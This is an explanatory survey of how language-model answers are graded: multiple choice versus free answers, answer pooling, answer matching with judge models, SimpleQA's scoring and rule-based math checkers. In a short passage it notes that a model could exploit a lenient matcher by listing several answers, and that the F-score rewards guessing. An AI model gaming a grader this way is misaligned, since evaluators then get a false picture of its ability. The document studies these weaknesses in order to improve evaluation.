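Multiple-choice scores stayed close to free-answer performance when models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to give a letter at once. Most reasoning models cannot do this, because they reason again as soon as they see the options. Qwen3 models allow users to turn reasoning off when the options appear, so Raman and colleagues compared them with the ordinary models. They subtracted what each model could score from the options alone, and counted a question as solved if either the model's free answer or its later choice was right. Even with these adjustments,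 all but one of the models did better when they could reason with the options in view.

When models saw only the answer options, the weakest reasoning model beat the strongest ordinary one. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 13 points above chance. Ovcharov, by contrast, found no clear benefit from having a single model reason more. Asking Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step raised its blind accuracy from 34.3% to 38.8% on 400 questions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible if the advantage of reasoning models comes from their training or general strength rather than from the extra text they write on a given question.

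The "none of the above" test replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct" to see what happens when the correct answer is missing. This option replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and a random distractor in the rest. With the question hidden, the average lead of reasoning models over ordinary ones fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points, partly because the reasoning models picked the new option 55.8% of the time, when it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that they often treated it as a trick question.

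Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than under standard multiple choice when they first worked on the question alone and were then given a set of options that included the replacement option. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 identified only 58% of the cases in which the right answer was missing. It seldom chose the replacement option when the right answer was present, so it didn't simply favor that option. These results are consistent with a model sometimes finding its answer by comparing the options instead of working it out.

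A correct choice of "none of the above" is weak evidence of understanding, since a model can make a mistake, fail to find its wrong result in the list, and choose that option for this reason alone. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, found such errors in a similar test that used the option "Something else". In about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty multiple-choice responses, the reasoning was wrong but the model correctly chose that option.

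After correction for the number of options, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options, which include harder distractors, than from MMLU's. But the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained scored higher on MMLU-Pro (34%) than on MMLU (19%) after correction. Apparently MMLU-Pro contains regularities that a classifier can learn but that models without such training mostly miss. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than ordinary models did from MMLU's.

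### Medical questions without their options

Nananukul and Kejriwal repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models. On the same 2,576 questions, twelve models averaged 82.3% with options and 50.9% without them, and every model's score dropped by at least 23 points.

| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 76.3% | 40.7% |
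| MedBullets (exam preparation) | 78.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all three | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| MedGemma 4B, all three | 78.8% | 38.8% |

Guessing accounts for about 12 points of the average 31-point difference, because a model that solved 50.9% of four-option questions and guessed on the rest would score about 63%. That leaves an average E of 19 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, E is about 15 points. MedGemma 4B, a small model specialised in medicine, lost the most.

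Multiple choice also made small models look more competitive. Each developer's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 percentage points with answer options and 13.4 points without them. However, the gap does not widen when measured in odds instead of percentage points, because the stronger models were already close to the maximum score on multiple choice.

### Other reasons for a lower score without options

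A model can also score lower on free answers because, without the options, a question may have more than one correct answer. One item in the medical set reads, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Many statements about that tooth are true, and a model has little chance of writing the one in the answer key. Even a clear question about the best next step in treating a patient may have several reasonable answers, only one of which was among the original options.

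Raman and colleagues tried to remove questions that make little sense without the options. They dropped those with phrases like "which of the following" and those that ended in the middle of a sentence, which reduced MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Searching for phrases catches the obvious cases but will miss some others. Nananukul and Kejriwal report no such filter, so an unknown part of their 31-point drop comes from these questions.

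A grader that is too strict would also make free answers look worse. Raman and colleagues used a program that compares numbers and algebraic expressions, and kept only questions whose reference answers it could process. This avoids the errors of judge models. But the program cannot recognise paraphrases, so if any answers in words passed the filter, it would have rejected correct synonyms. This could explain some of the very large gaps in their results.

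The medical study used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge each free answer against the answer key. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections, so it is unlikely that more than about 11% of all rejections were wrong. Even at that rate, fair grading would have raised the average score without options by only five or six points, so strict matching cannot explain most of the drop. But the veterinarian mainly checked whether answers matched the key, so the review does not measure how often a model gave a different answer that a doctor would also have accepted.

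The models also probably wrote much less reasoning when the options were absent. Counting prompts and responses together, they used about 2,180 tokens per question with options and about 690 without, and the options are far too short to account for the difference. Qwen 3.5 9B went from about 5,700 tokens to about 530, and its score fell by 36.8 points. A comparison that held the amount of reasoning constant might show a smaller drop.

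### Tasks that make sense without options

Some tasks avoid both underspecified questions and difficult grading. Song and colleagues took 300 short-answer, grade-school word problems from GSM8K and added answer options. Some wrong options were 5% or 20% away from the correct number, and others combined numbers from the problem in the wrong way. The last option was always "Something else".

In late 2024, five models did significantly better with short answers than with multiple choice in eight of fifteen comparisons and significantly worse in two. This somewhat overstates the difficulty of multiple choice, because four of the eight came from a version in which "Something else" was always correct. GPT-4o scored 92.0% with short answers and 91.3% when the right number was always among the options. It had little room for improvement, but the options clearly gave it no large advantage.

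The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, scored 48.0% with short answers but only 10.7% when it had to choose from a list that always contained the right number. Its reasoning was correct in 46.3% of the multiple-choice responses, so most of the drop came after the calculation, when it had to select an option.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that removing options could help much stronger models too. They studied theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. In the HiToM benchmark, characters move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. The model has to say where the object is, where one character thinks it is, or where one character thinks another thinks it is, up to four levels of belief. The answer is always a container named in the story, so the question can be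 answered without options and a free answer is easy to grade.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Gong and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning. When the models saw options, they often jumped between them and looked for reasons to justify them, whereas without options they followed the story from one event to the next. Raman and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning models, but comparing options could explain both results. It works well when a model can check each option, as with an equation, but badly when every option is a plausible container and only the order of events shows which is correct.

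Another possible explanation is that some responses may have reached the length limit before giving an answer. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens where a model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,048 tokens in English. If going through a long list of options lengthened the reasoning, removing the list would help the model finish within the limit. In a separate experiment, stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score to 70.6%, even with the options present.

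The same researchers also had models reason before seeing the options and then choose one. This helped on HiToM but not on two other theory-of-mind benchmarks, whose questions are less precise and can depend on the options for part of their meaning. One question is why Xiao Hong smiles at another girl while they watch other children play. The answer marked correct is that she is suggesting they make new friends together. A model that had not seen the options decided that the smile might signal an agreement to go to the park, which is a reasonable guess but was not one of the options.

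### Pooling the options of several questions

Removing the options changes several things at once, including how answers have to be graded. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) proposes answer pooling, which keeps the exact grading of multiple choice but makes elimination harder. The evaluator combines the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list, and the model must assign a different option to each question.

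Five four-option questions produce a pool of 20. A model that guesses on the five questions separately gets them all right with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. In the pool there are 20 options for the first question, 19 for the next and so on, which gives

1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 1/1,860,480,

or about 5 in 10 million. For N questions and M options, the general formula is (M − N)!/M!.

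The method separates recognising an answer from eliminating the other options. If only one option in the pool answers a question, a model that recognises it should pick it as readily from a list of 20 as from a list of four. A model that picked it from four by ruling out the other three must also rule out the answers to neighbouring questions when the list grows to 20. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the drop in accuracy between the two lists the "elimination credit".

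| Model | QuALITY (long passages) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% → 92.3% | 89.8% → 88.6% | 88.7% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% → 69.0% | 56.1% → 44.2% | 42.4% → 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% → 46.7% | 42.6% → 25.0% | 31.6% → 23.4% |

The strongest model lost about 1 point on MMLU-Pro, 3 on QuALITY and 7.5 on GPQA. Weaker models lost far more on QuALITY, up to 24 points. All the models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting where possible, so the results may not apply to models that compare options at length.

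Eltahir and colleagues tested whether a long list of options is harder simply because it is long. They kept the pool the same size but replaced every wrong option with the correct answer to a question from another group. Five models averaged 75.8% on ordinary multiple choice, 59.6% with the normal pool and 84.2% with the unrelated one. The length of the list and the need to answer five questions together were therefore not enough to lower the scores. The test gives less evidence about whether long lists make close comparisons harder, because answers about a different passage are easy to dismiss.

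Some pooled questions also have more than one defensible answer. In QuALITY, at least two of three screening models flagged another suitable option for 7.5% of the questions. The strongest model's loss on QuALITY is smaller than 7.5%, so ambiguity could account for much of it.

Pooling still shows the model the correct answer, so it cannot measure whether the model would have produced that answer itself. This may be one reason the best models lose so little from pooling, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 24 points in the medical study. A model can recognise an answer among 20 options without being able to recall it, just as people learning a language often recognise words they can't recall.

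In another test for missing answers that used the same pools, Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" where no answer was available. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an answer instead of "none" for 17% of the questions whose answers had been deleted. Seven of the eight open-weight models did so for 87% to 100%. In ordinary multiple choice with "none of these" printed as an option, every model made this mistake less often, at rates between 10% and 56%. How often a model rejects all the answers thus depends heavily on whether "none of these" is listed among the options.

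### Questionnaires about values and opinions

Researchers also use multiple-choice questions to study the values and political opinions that models express. These questions have no correct answer, so the options cannot inflate accuracy, but they can lead a model to express an opinion it otherwise would not. For example, a model asked whether inheritance taxes should rise might normally set out arguments on both sides. If it has to choose between "agree" and "disagree", the evaluator records a position.

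In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues studied how language models respond to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. Most earlier studies that used the test had forced models to pick one of its options. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered substantially differently when they were free not to choose, and that the answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice and on small changes in wording. The answers changed again when models could give open-ended responses.

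These results concern models available by early 2024, and the effect varies in size between models. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey experiment, for example, option letters matched written answers much more often for the largest Llama 2 model than for the smallest.

A forced choice can still be useful if a model will have to make such choices in practice, for instance when a company uses it to sort comments into "agree" and "disagree". But it is a poor predictor of what the model will write when a user asks about inheritance tax. Suppose a model gives a balanced answer 80% of the time, supports higher taxes 15% of the time and opposes them 5% of the time. When forced to choose, it might support them in three cases out of four, or in every case, and researchers would not learn that it usually takes no side. To find that out, they have to collect free answers and classify the position each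 one takes, which brings back the problem of grading open text.

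## Checking a free-form answer against a reference

Open text is easiest to grade when the benchmark includes a correct answer, because the grader then only has to decide whether a response means the same as this reference answer. Evaluators have automated that decision by comparing strings, counting shared words, comparing numerical representations of the two texts and, most recently, asking a language model whether the two texts match.

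### From matching words to matching meaning

Suppose the question is "Why do people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon?" and the reference answer is "The Moon rotates exactly once during each orbit." One model writes, "One spin takes the Moon as long as one trip around Earth", which is correct. Another writes, "The Moon rotates exactly twice during each orbit", which is wrong. The table shows how each method scores the two answers, using invented embedding values.

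| Method | Correct paraphrase | Wrong near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.50 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Language model as matcher | Match | No match |

Exact match accepts a response only if its text is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It rejects both responses here.

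Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the response's words that occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. F1 is then 2PR/(P + R). The near-copy shares seven of its eight words with the reference. The paraphrase shares only "the" and "Moon", so P = 2/12, R = 2/8 and F1 = 0.20.

The ROUGE measures were developed for summaries. ROUGE-2 recall is the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the response, here five of seven for the near-copy and one of seven for the paraphrase. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the geometric mean of the precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words, lowered if the response is shorter than the reference. The near-copy scores (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.50. The paraphrase scores zero because it shares no three-word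 sequence with the reference.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) points out that such measures capture surface similarity and miss when different wordings have the same meaning. This is a particular problem for chat models, whose answers are long and varied.

Embedding similarity partly fixes this. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v, u·v/(|u||v|). The network may place "spin" close to "rotates", but it may also place "twice" close to "once". With the values in the table, no cutoff would accept the paraphrase and reject the near-copy.

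*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared string methods with human grading of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, each with a list of acceptable short answers. Individual human graders agreed almost perfectly with their own majority vote (Scott's π of 0.96). Agreement with that vote was only about 0.32 for exact match, 0.64 for a looser rule that accepts any response containing a listed answer, and 0.88 for the best language model grader. The looser rule still ranked the nine models almost exactly as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.99), because its errors affected the models in similar ways. A crude method can therefore identify the better of two models even when it gives both the wrong score.

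### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues use the following procedure for answer matching:

1. The model under test receives the question without any options. It can reason as long as it likes, up to a token limit, and puts its final answer between two tags.
2. A program copies out the text between the tags.
3. A second language model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the copied response. Its prompt says to check only whether the response matches the reference, and not whether the response is correct.
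4. The matcher ends its output with 1 for a match or 0 for no match, and the program records the verdict.

The prompt also defines a match. The response must cover everything in the reference, in any wording, and may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". A number r matches a reference number a if |r − a| is less than 1% of their mean. The matcher needs the question because what counts as equivalent depends on it. For example, "Michelle" sufficiently answers a question about the name of Barack Obama's wife, but not one about her full name.

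### Why matching is usually easier than judging

A model can grade answers to questions it could not have answered itself if it has a reference to compare them with. It only has to decide whether the response means the same as the reference in the context of the question, which may take no more than recognising a paraphrase or converting a unit. Without a reference, a model often has to solve the problem itself to judge the response reliably.

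In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps language models grade responses. They collected 2,000 responses to reasoning questions, and human annotators judged half of the responses correct. Twelve models then graded the responses with and without the reference answers. Eleven were less accurate without them, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The exception was a 1-billion-parameter model that did no better than guessing in either case.

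Even with a reference, a grader's accuracy depends on the type of answer. The best grader in the test, gpt-oss-120b, judged 98.0% of numerical answers correctly, but only 91.4% of answers in words. Common errors included rejecting a list of correct values because they were in a different order. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best graders judged 87.9% of these correctly. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, slightly more than the 70.9% a program would get by rejecting every response.

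For some tasks, matching an answer to a reference is harder than checking the answer directly. Suppose a question asks for any network in which the shortest route from point A to point B takes three steps. A program can quickly find the shortest route in a proposed network. Comparing the network with a reference is much less useful, because countless different networks satisfy the condition. Even when the response and the reference have the same structure, their points may have different names, and there are 3,628,800 ways to pair up the points of two ten-point networks. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but the general problem is difficult. Chandak and colleagues call it NP-hard, though nobody had proved that when they wrote. Proofs are similarly hard to match, since it can take an expert to tell whether two of them make the same argument.

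### Agreement with rules and with people

Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A rule-based checker can grade these answers, so they used it as the standard for comparison. A multiple-choice version of the problems already existed. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems and calculated how well each method's verdicts agreed with the checker's.

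| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring of the options | 0.07 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Options judged true or false one at a time | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

In 85% of its errors, standard multiple choice counted a problem as solved although the model's free answer was wrong. Judging the options one at a time gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to answer matching's 52%, but its π of 0.43 shows that it often credited the model for different problems.

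The first three methods have low values partly because each tests the model a second time, under a different prompt, whereas the judge and the matchers grade the same text as the checker. If a model solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next, π falls even when both attempts are graded correctly. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two DeepSeek-V3 rows, where the same model grades the same answers and only the reference differs.

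A program can check answers to MATH, so evaluators need a matcher more for answers written in words. Two of the researchers graded about 800 such responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand. The responses came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The graders used web searches and calculators, and also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer.

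Many questions failed that test. A language model first removed the MMLU-Pro questions that depended on their options, which cut the benchmark from about 12,000 questions to 5,500. Human graders then kept 493 of the 800 questions sampled from the remainder. GPQA Diamond fell from 198 questions to 126. The filter removed many MMLU-Pro questions in law, psychology and history, so the results apply mainly to science and engineering.

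On the questions that remained, the larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong answers they accepted. The humans were not experts in every subject, so they also graded by comparing responses with the reference. The study therefore does not test whether the references were right.

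Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed the ranking of 17 models. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably, while some small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which had looked nearly solved in 2025, dropped by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. The choice of matcher mattered much less. Using DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the matcher gave slightly different rankings, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers saw no sign that the matchers were biased toward their own answers.

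Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 was the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. The matcher adds a small expense, but all the models wrote shorter responses when they saw no options. In one example, Gemma 3 27B calculated a change in entropy of about 2.88 joules per kelvin in both formats. With options, it then had to deal with its result not being listed, and it chose 3.2 as the nearest. The correct answer was 0. The saving may not apply to questions where a model needs to reason at the same length in either format.

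### Several right answers and vague answers

If a question has two correct answers and the benchmark lists only one, even a perfect matcher will reject the other. Benchmark authors can list all the answers or make the question more specific. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with Chicago or a law firm, but "In which city did they meet?" has one answer.

People also disagree more when the reference leaves room for interpretation. Badshah and Sajjad had three people grade 100 responses per model on each of three datasets. On TriviaQA, which asks for short facts, all three agreed on 93% to 99% of the responses, depending on the model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions and need longer answers, they agreed on only 82% to 86%. A majority vote among three judge models usually brought the verdicts closer to the human majority, but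 a gap remained on TruthfulQA, where the judges marked 48% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers correct and the humans marked 55%.

Judges can also accept answers that are too vague. Thakur and colleagues examined the errors of a small Llama 2 model and found that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave too little detail, such as "Edward" for the Tudor king Edward VI. Some weaker judges accepted the reply "Sure" to a trivia question, or rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference answers. The judges in the study were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

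A model could also try to exploit a lenient matcher by listing several answers. Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows a response to include "additional possible correct answers", and they did not test whether models could exploit this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

### Benchmarks built for short answers

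Some benchmarks avoid ambiguity by using questions written especially for answer matching. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and it stayed in the set only if a second person independently gave the same answer as the writer. The writers also had to find at least one wrong answer among four responses from OpenAI models, which kept the questions difficult.

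A language model compares each response with the reference and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Naming both players is incorrect, even if the response expresses doubt about van Dijk.

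With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, SimpleQA's main score is

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

The F-score is the harmonic mean of two proportions, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among attempted questions. It can reward guessing even when the model is probably wrong. Wei and colleagues show that a model always raises its expected score by answering when it is more than 50% sure, but the actual threshold is lower. The F-score equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of all questions and attempted questions. Answering one more question therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability p, adds 2 to the numerator, so the expected score rises whenever p is greater than F/2, where F is the current score. A model with an F-score of 50% raises its expected score by guessing even if it is only 26% sure.

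Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. This can separate models with nearly equal F-scores. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F-score on a revised version of SimpleQA (28.3% and 28.2%). Of all the questions, Opus attempted 35.5% and answered 19.2% correctly, while Flash attempted 96.9% and answered 27.8% correctly. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Opus would have scored about +3 points per 100 questions and Flash about −41.

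Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) present the revised version in *SimpleQA Verified*. To find weak spots in the grading, they had a model grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses that received the most inconsistent grades. Numerical answers were one weak spot. The original grader had rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical reference, with no tolerance for small counts, about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. They also changed the rule for hedging, so that a response that mentions several candidate answers counts as not attempted unless it settles on one.

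SimpleQA Verified uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very difficult questions, also relies on answer matching. So does HLE-Diamond, the version in Artificial Analysis's current index.

SimpleQA tests what a model remembers, and models with search tools score nearly 100% on the revised version. A good score doesn't guarantee accuracy in longer writing. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions alone and as parts of longer requests, and found systematic differences in the answers. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for the date, but get it wrong in an account of his life.

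### Wrong references and judges that overrule them

A wrong reference causes even a perfect matcher to reject a correct answer. To estimate how often this might happen in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grading model marked 56 answers as incorrect. In 15 cases the grader was wrong, and in 13 the person had misread a source or given an incomplete answer. The remaining 28, about 3% of the 1,000, were due to problems with the questions or references. Sometimes reputable sources disagreed, for instance about when Richard Nixon left the Naval Reserve.

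Haas and colleagues removed a much larger share, 145 of 1,218 questions, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. But they had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models are more likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is itself wrong. Selecting difficult questions can therefore increase the share of faulty questions in a benchmark.

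A judge model may also ignore the reference when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones. For each question, the judge graded two responses, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the false one, against both references. An ideal judge would accept a response only when it agreed with the reference provided. The false references were either random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, or plausible alternatives. For example, one plausible alternative replaced "volcanoes" with "glaciers" as the answer to what Iceland is made up of.

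The researchers tested 13 judges on four datasets, using SimpleQA's grading prompt. The effects were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the accuracy of six judges on SciQ with the original references and with the false ones.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
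| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting responses that matched the false reference. With random swaps on SciQ, it accepted only 14% of these responses. In another dataset, one false reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong and that the enemy was Shere Khan, and it rejected the response that matched the reference.

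Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Having it reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although the same prompt helped with plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not solve the problem. This holds for model size within the families they tested, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the non-reasoning one. The problem therefore matters most for evaluators who use cheaper or older judges, including GPT-4.1, the grader for SimpleQA Verified.

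Judges' departures from wrong references probably have little effect on an ordinary benchmark. If 3% of references are wrong and a judge's accuracy on those questions falls by 22 points, as GPT-4o's did on SciQ when plausible alternatives replaced the references, its overall accuracy at matching answers to references falls by only about 0.7 points. Some of those departures would also credit a model for a true answer.

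It would be more worrying if judges misgraded difficult questions where the reference is right and their own answer is wrong, but the study found little measurable harm from such conflicts. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and used the judge's own answer as the replacement. The judges graded about equally accurately with either reference, probably because they held these mistaken beliefs less firmly than the well-known facts in the other tests. The greatest risk is in benchmarks that deliberately contradict well-known facts, for instance to test whether a model can reason from an imaginary premise.

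## Checking final answers in mathematics

In mathematics, a model can write a solution of any length, and a rule-based checker can often grade the final answer by calculation, without answer options or a judge model. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that work on reasoning models has concentrated on mathematics and programming because competitions and exams supply many problems and simple rules can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, adds in *AI in math* that the hardest problems reach the frontier of human knowledge, so test authors have room to raise the difficulty. Much of the research on checkers comes from reinforcement learning, where developers have a model write many solutions and reward it for each one that the checker accepts.

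### From a written solution to a verdict

Suppose a question asks for the side of a square whose diagonal is 1, and the reference answer is √2/2. The model concludes that each side is 1/√2 units. A typical rule-based checker handles this in five steps:

1. **Format.** The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually inside the command `\boxed{}` of LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics.
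2. **Extraction.** The program copies the contents of the last box. It has to count braces, because the code for this fraction, `\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}`, has closing braces of its own. A program that stopped at the first one would copy only `\frac{1`.
3. **Normalisation.** The program deletes spaces and the word "units", and replaces variant commands with standard ones.
4. **Parsing.** It converts the text into a mathematical object, here 1 divided by the square root of 2, that algebra software such as the Python library SymPy can manipulate.
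5. **Equivalence.** It subtracts the reference from the answer and simplifies. Since 1/√2 − √2/2 = 0, the answer is correct. Alternatively, it calculates both as decimals (0.7071…) and checks that they agree within some tolerance.

A checker can mark a correct answer wrong (a false reject), which lowers its sensitivity, or mark a wrong answer correct (a false accept), which lowers its specificity. Failures in the first four steps mostly cause false rejects, because a program that finds no box or cannot read its contents usually gives no credit.

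The fifth step has a theoretical limit. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether two formulas are equal if the formulas can contain a variable, rational numbers, π, ln 2, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Most benchmark answers are far simpler. For example, one problem is to find the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, if no three cross at the same point. The reference answer is the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and a model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Both are polynomials of degree 4, and two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than four points. Both give 0 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and both give 1 for n = 4, so they agree at five points and must be the same polynomial.

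A rule-based checker nevertheless rejected the answer, probably because the reference answer used the notation Cₙ⁴, which a parser can also read as Cₙ raised to the fourth power.

### Answers that are equal but look different

The table shows how simple comparison rules go wrong.

| Task | Reference | Response | Rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve x² − 2x − 3 = 0 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | Compare in order | False reject |
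| Find where two lines cross | (−1, 3) | (3, −1) | Ignore the order | False accept |
| Solve x² < 4 | (−2, 2) | [−2, 2] | Compare the endpoints | False accept |
| Say where 1/(x + 4) is defined | (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) | All real numbers except −4 | Parse as intervals | False reject |
| Find an acute angle | π/4 | 45° | Compare the numbers | False reject |
| Integrate 2 sin x cos x | sin² x + C | −cos² x + C | Subtract and require zero | False reject |
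| Find a partial pressure | 26.3 torr | 26.32 torr | Require equal numbers | False reject |
| Count some integers | 1,009 | 1,010 | Allow an error of 1% | False accept |

A rule that corrects grading for one type of answer can cause errors for another. For example, a checker can ignore order when comparing sets of solutions, but not when comparing coordinates of points. The text "(−2, 2)" can mean a point or an interval, depending on the question. Many rule-based checkers can't tell which is meant because they compare the model's answer with the reference answer without using the question.

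Answers with free parameters need a separate test. One of Ma and colleagues' examples asks for the line perpendicular to the surface z = x² + y² at the point where x = 4 and y = 1. The reference is x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t. A rule-based checker rejected an answer that differed only in leaving out "x =", "y =" and "z =". A correct answer can also parametrize the line differently. For example, (12 − 16s, 3 − 4s, 16 + 2s) is the same line, but subtracting it from the reference coordinate by coordinate does not give zero. The test has to check that the directions (8, 2, −1) and (−16, −4, 2) are multiples of each other, and that the point (12, 3, 16) lies on the reference line, which it does at t = 1. Integrals need a different rule, because correct answers such as sin² x + C and −cos² x + C can differ by a constant.

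Rounding can cause a checker to reject correct answers, and allowing for it can cause the checker to accept wrong ones. The partial pressure in the table also comes from Ma and colleagues, and the rejected answer was more precise than the reference, because 0.7 × 37.6 is exactly 26.32. A tolerance of 1% would fix this, but it would also accept 22/7 as the value of π, or a large count that is off by one.

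### Programs and models as checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three common rule-based checkers make such errors. They took 1,000 problems from each of four sets of mathematical training problems, had models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide whether each answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.93). The table shows the share of correct answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that each checker accepted. The last row covers a set of general science questions.

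| Problems | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
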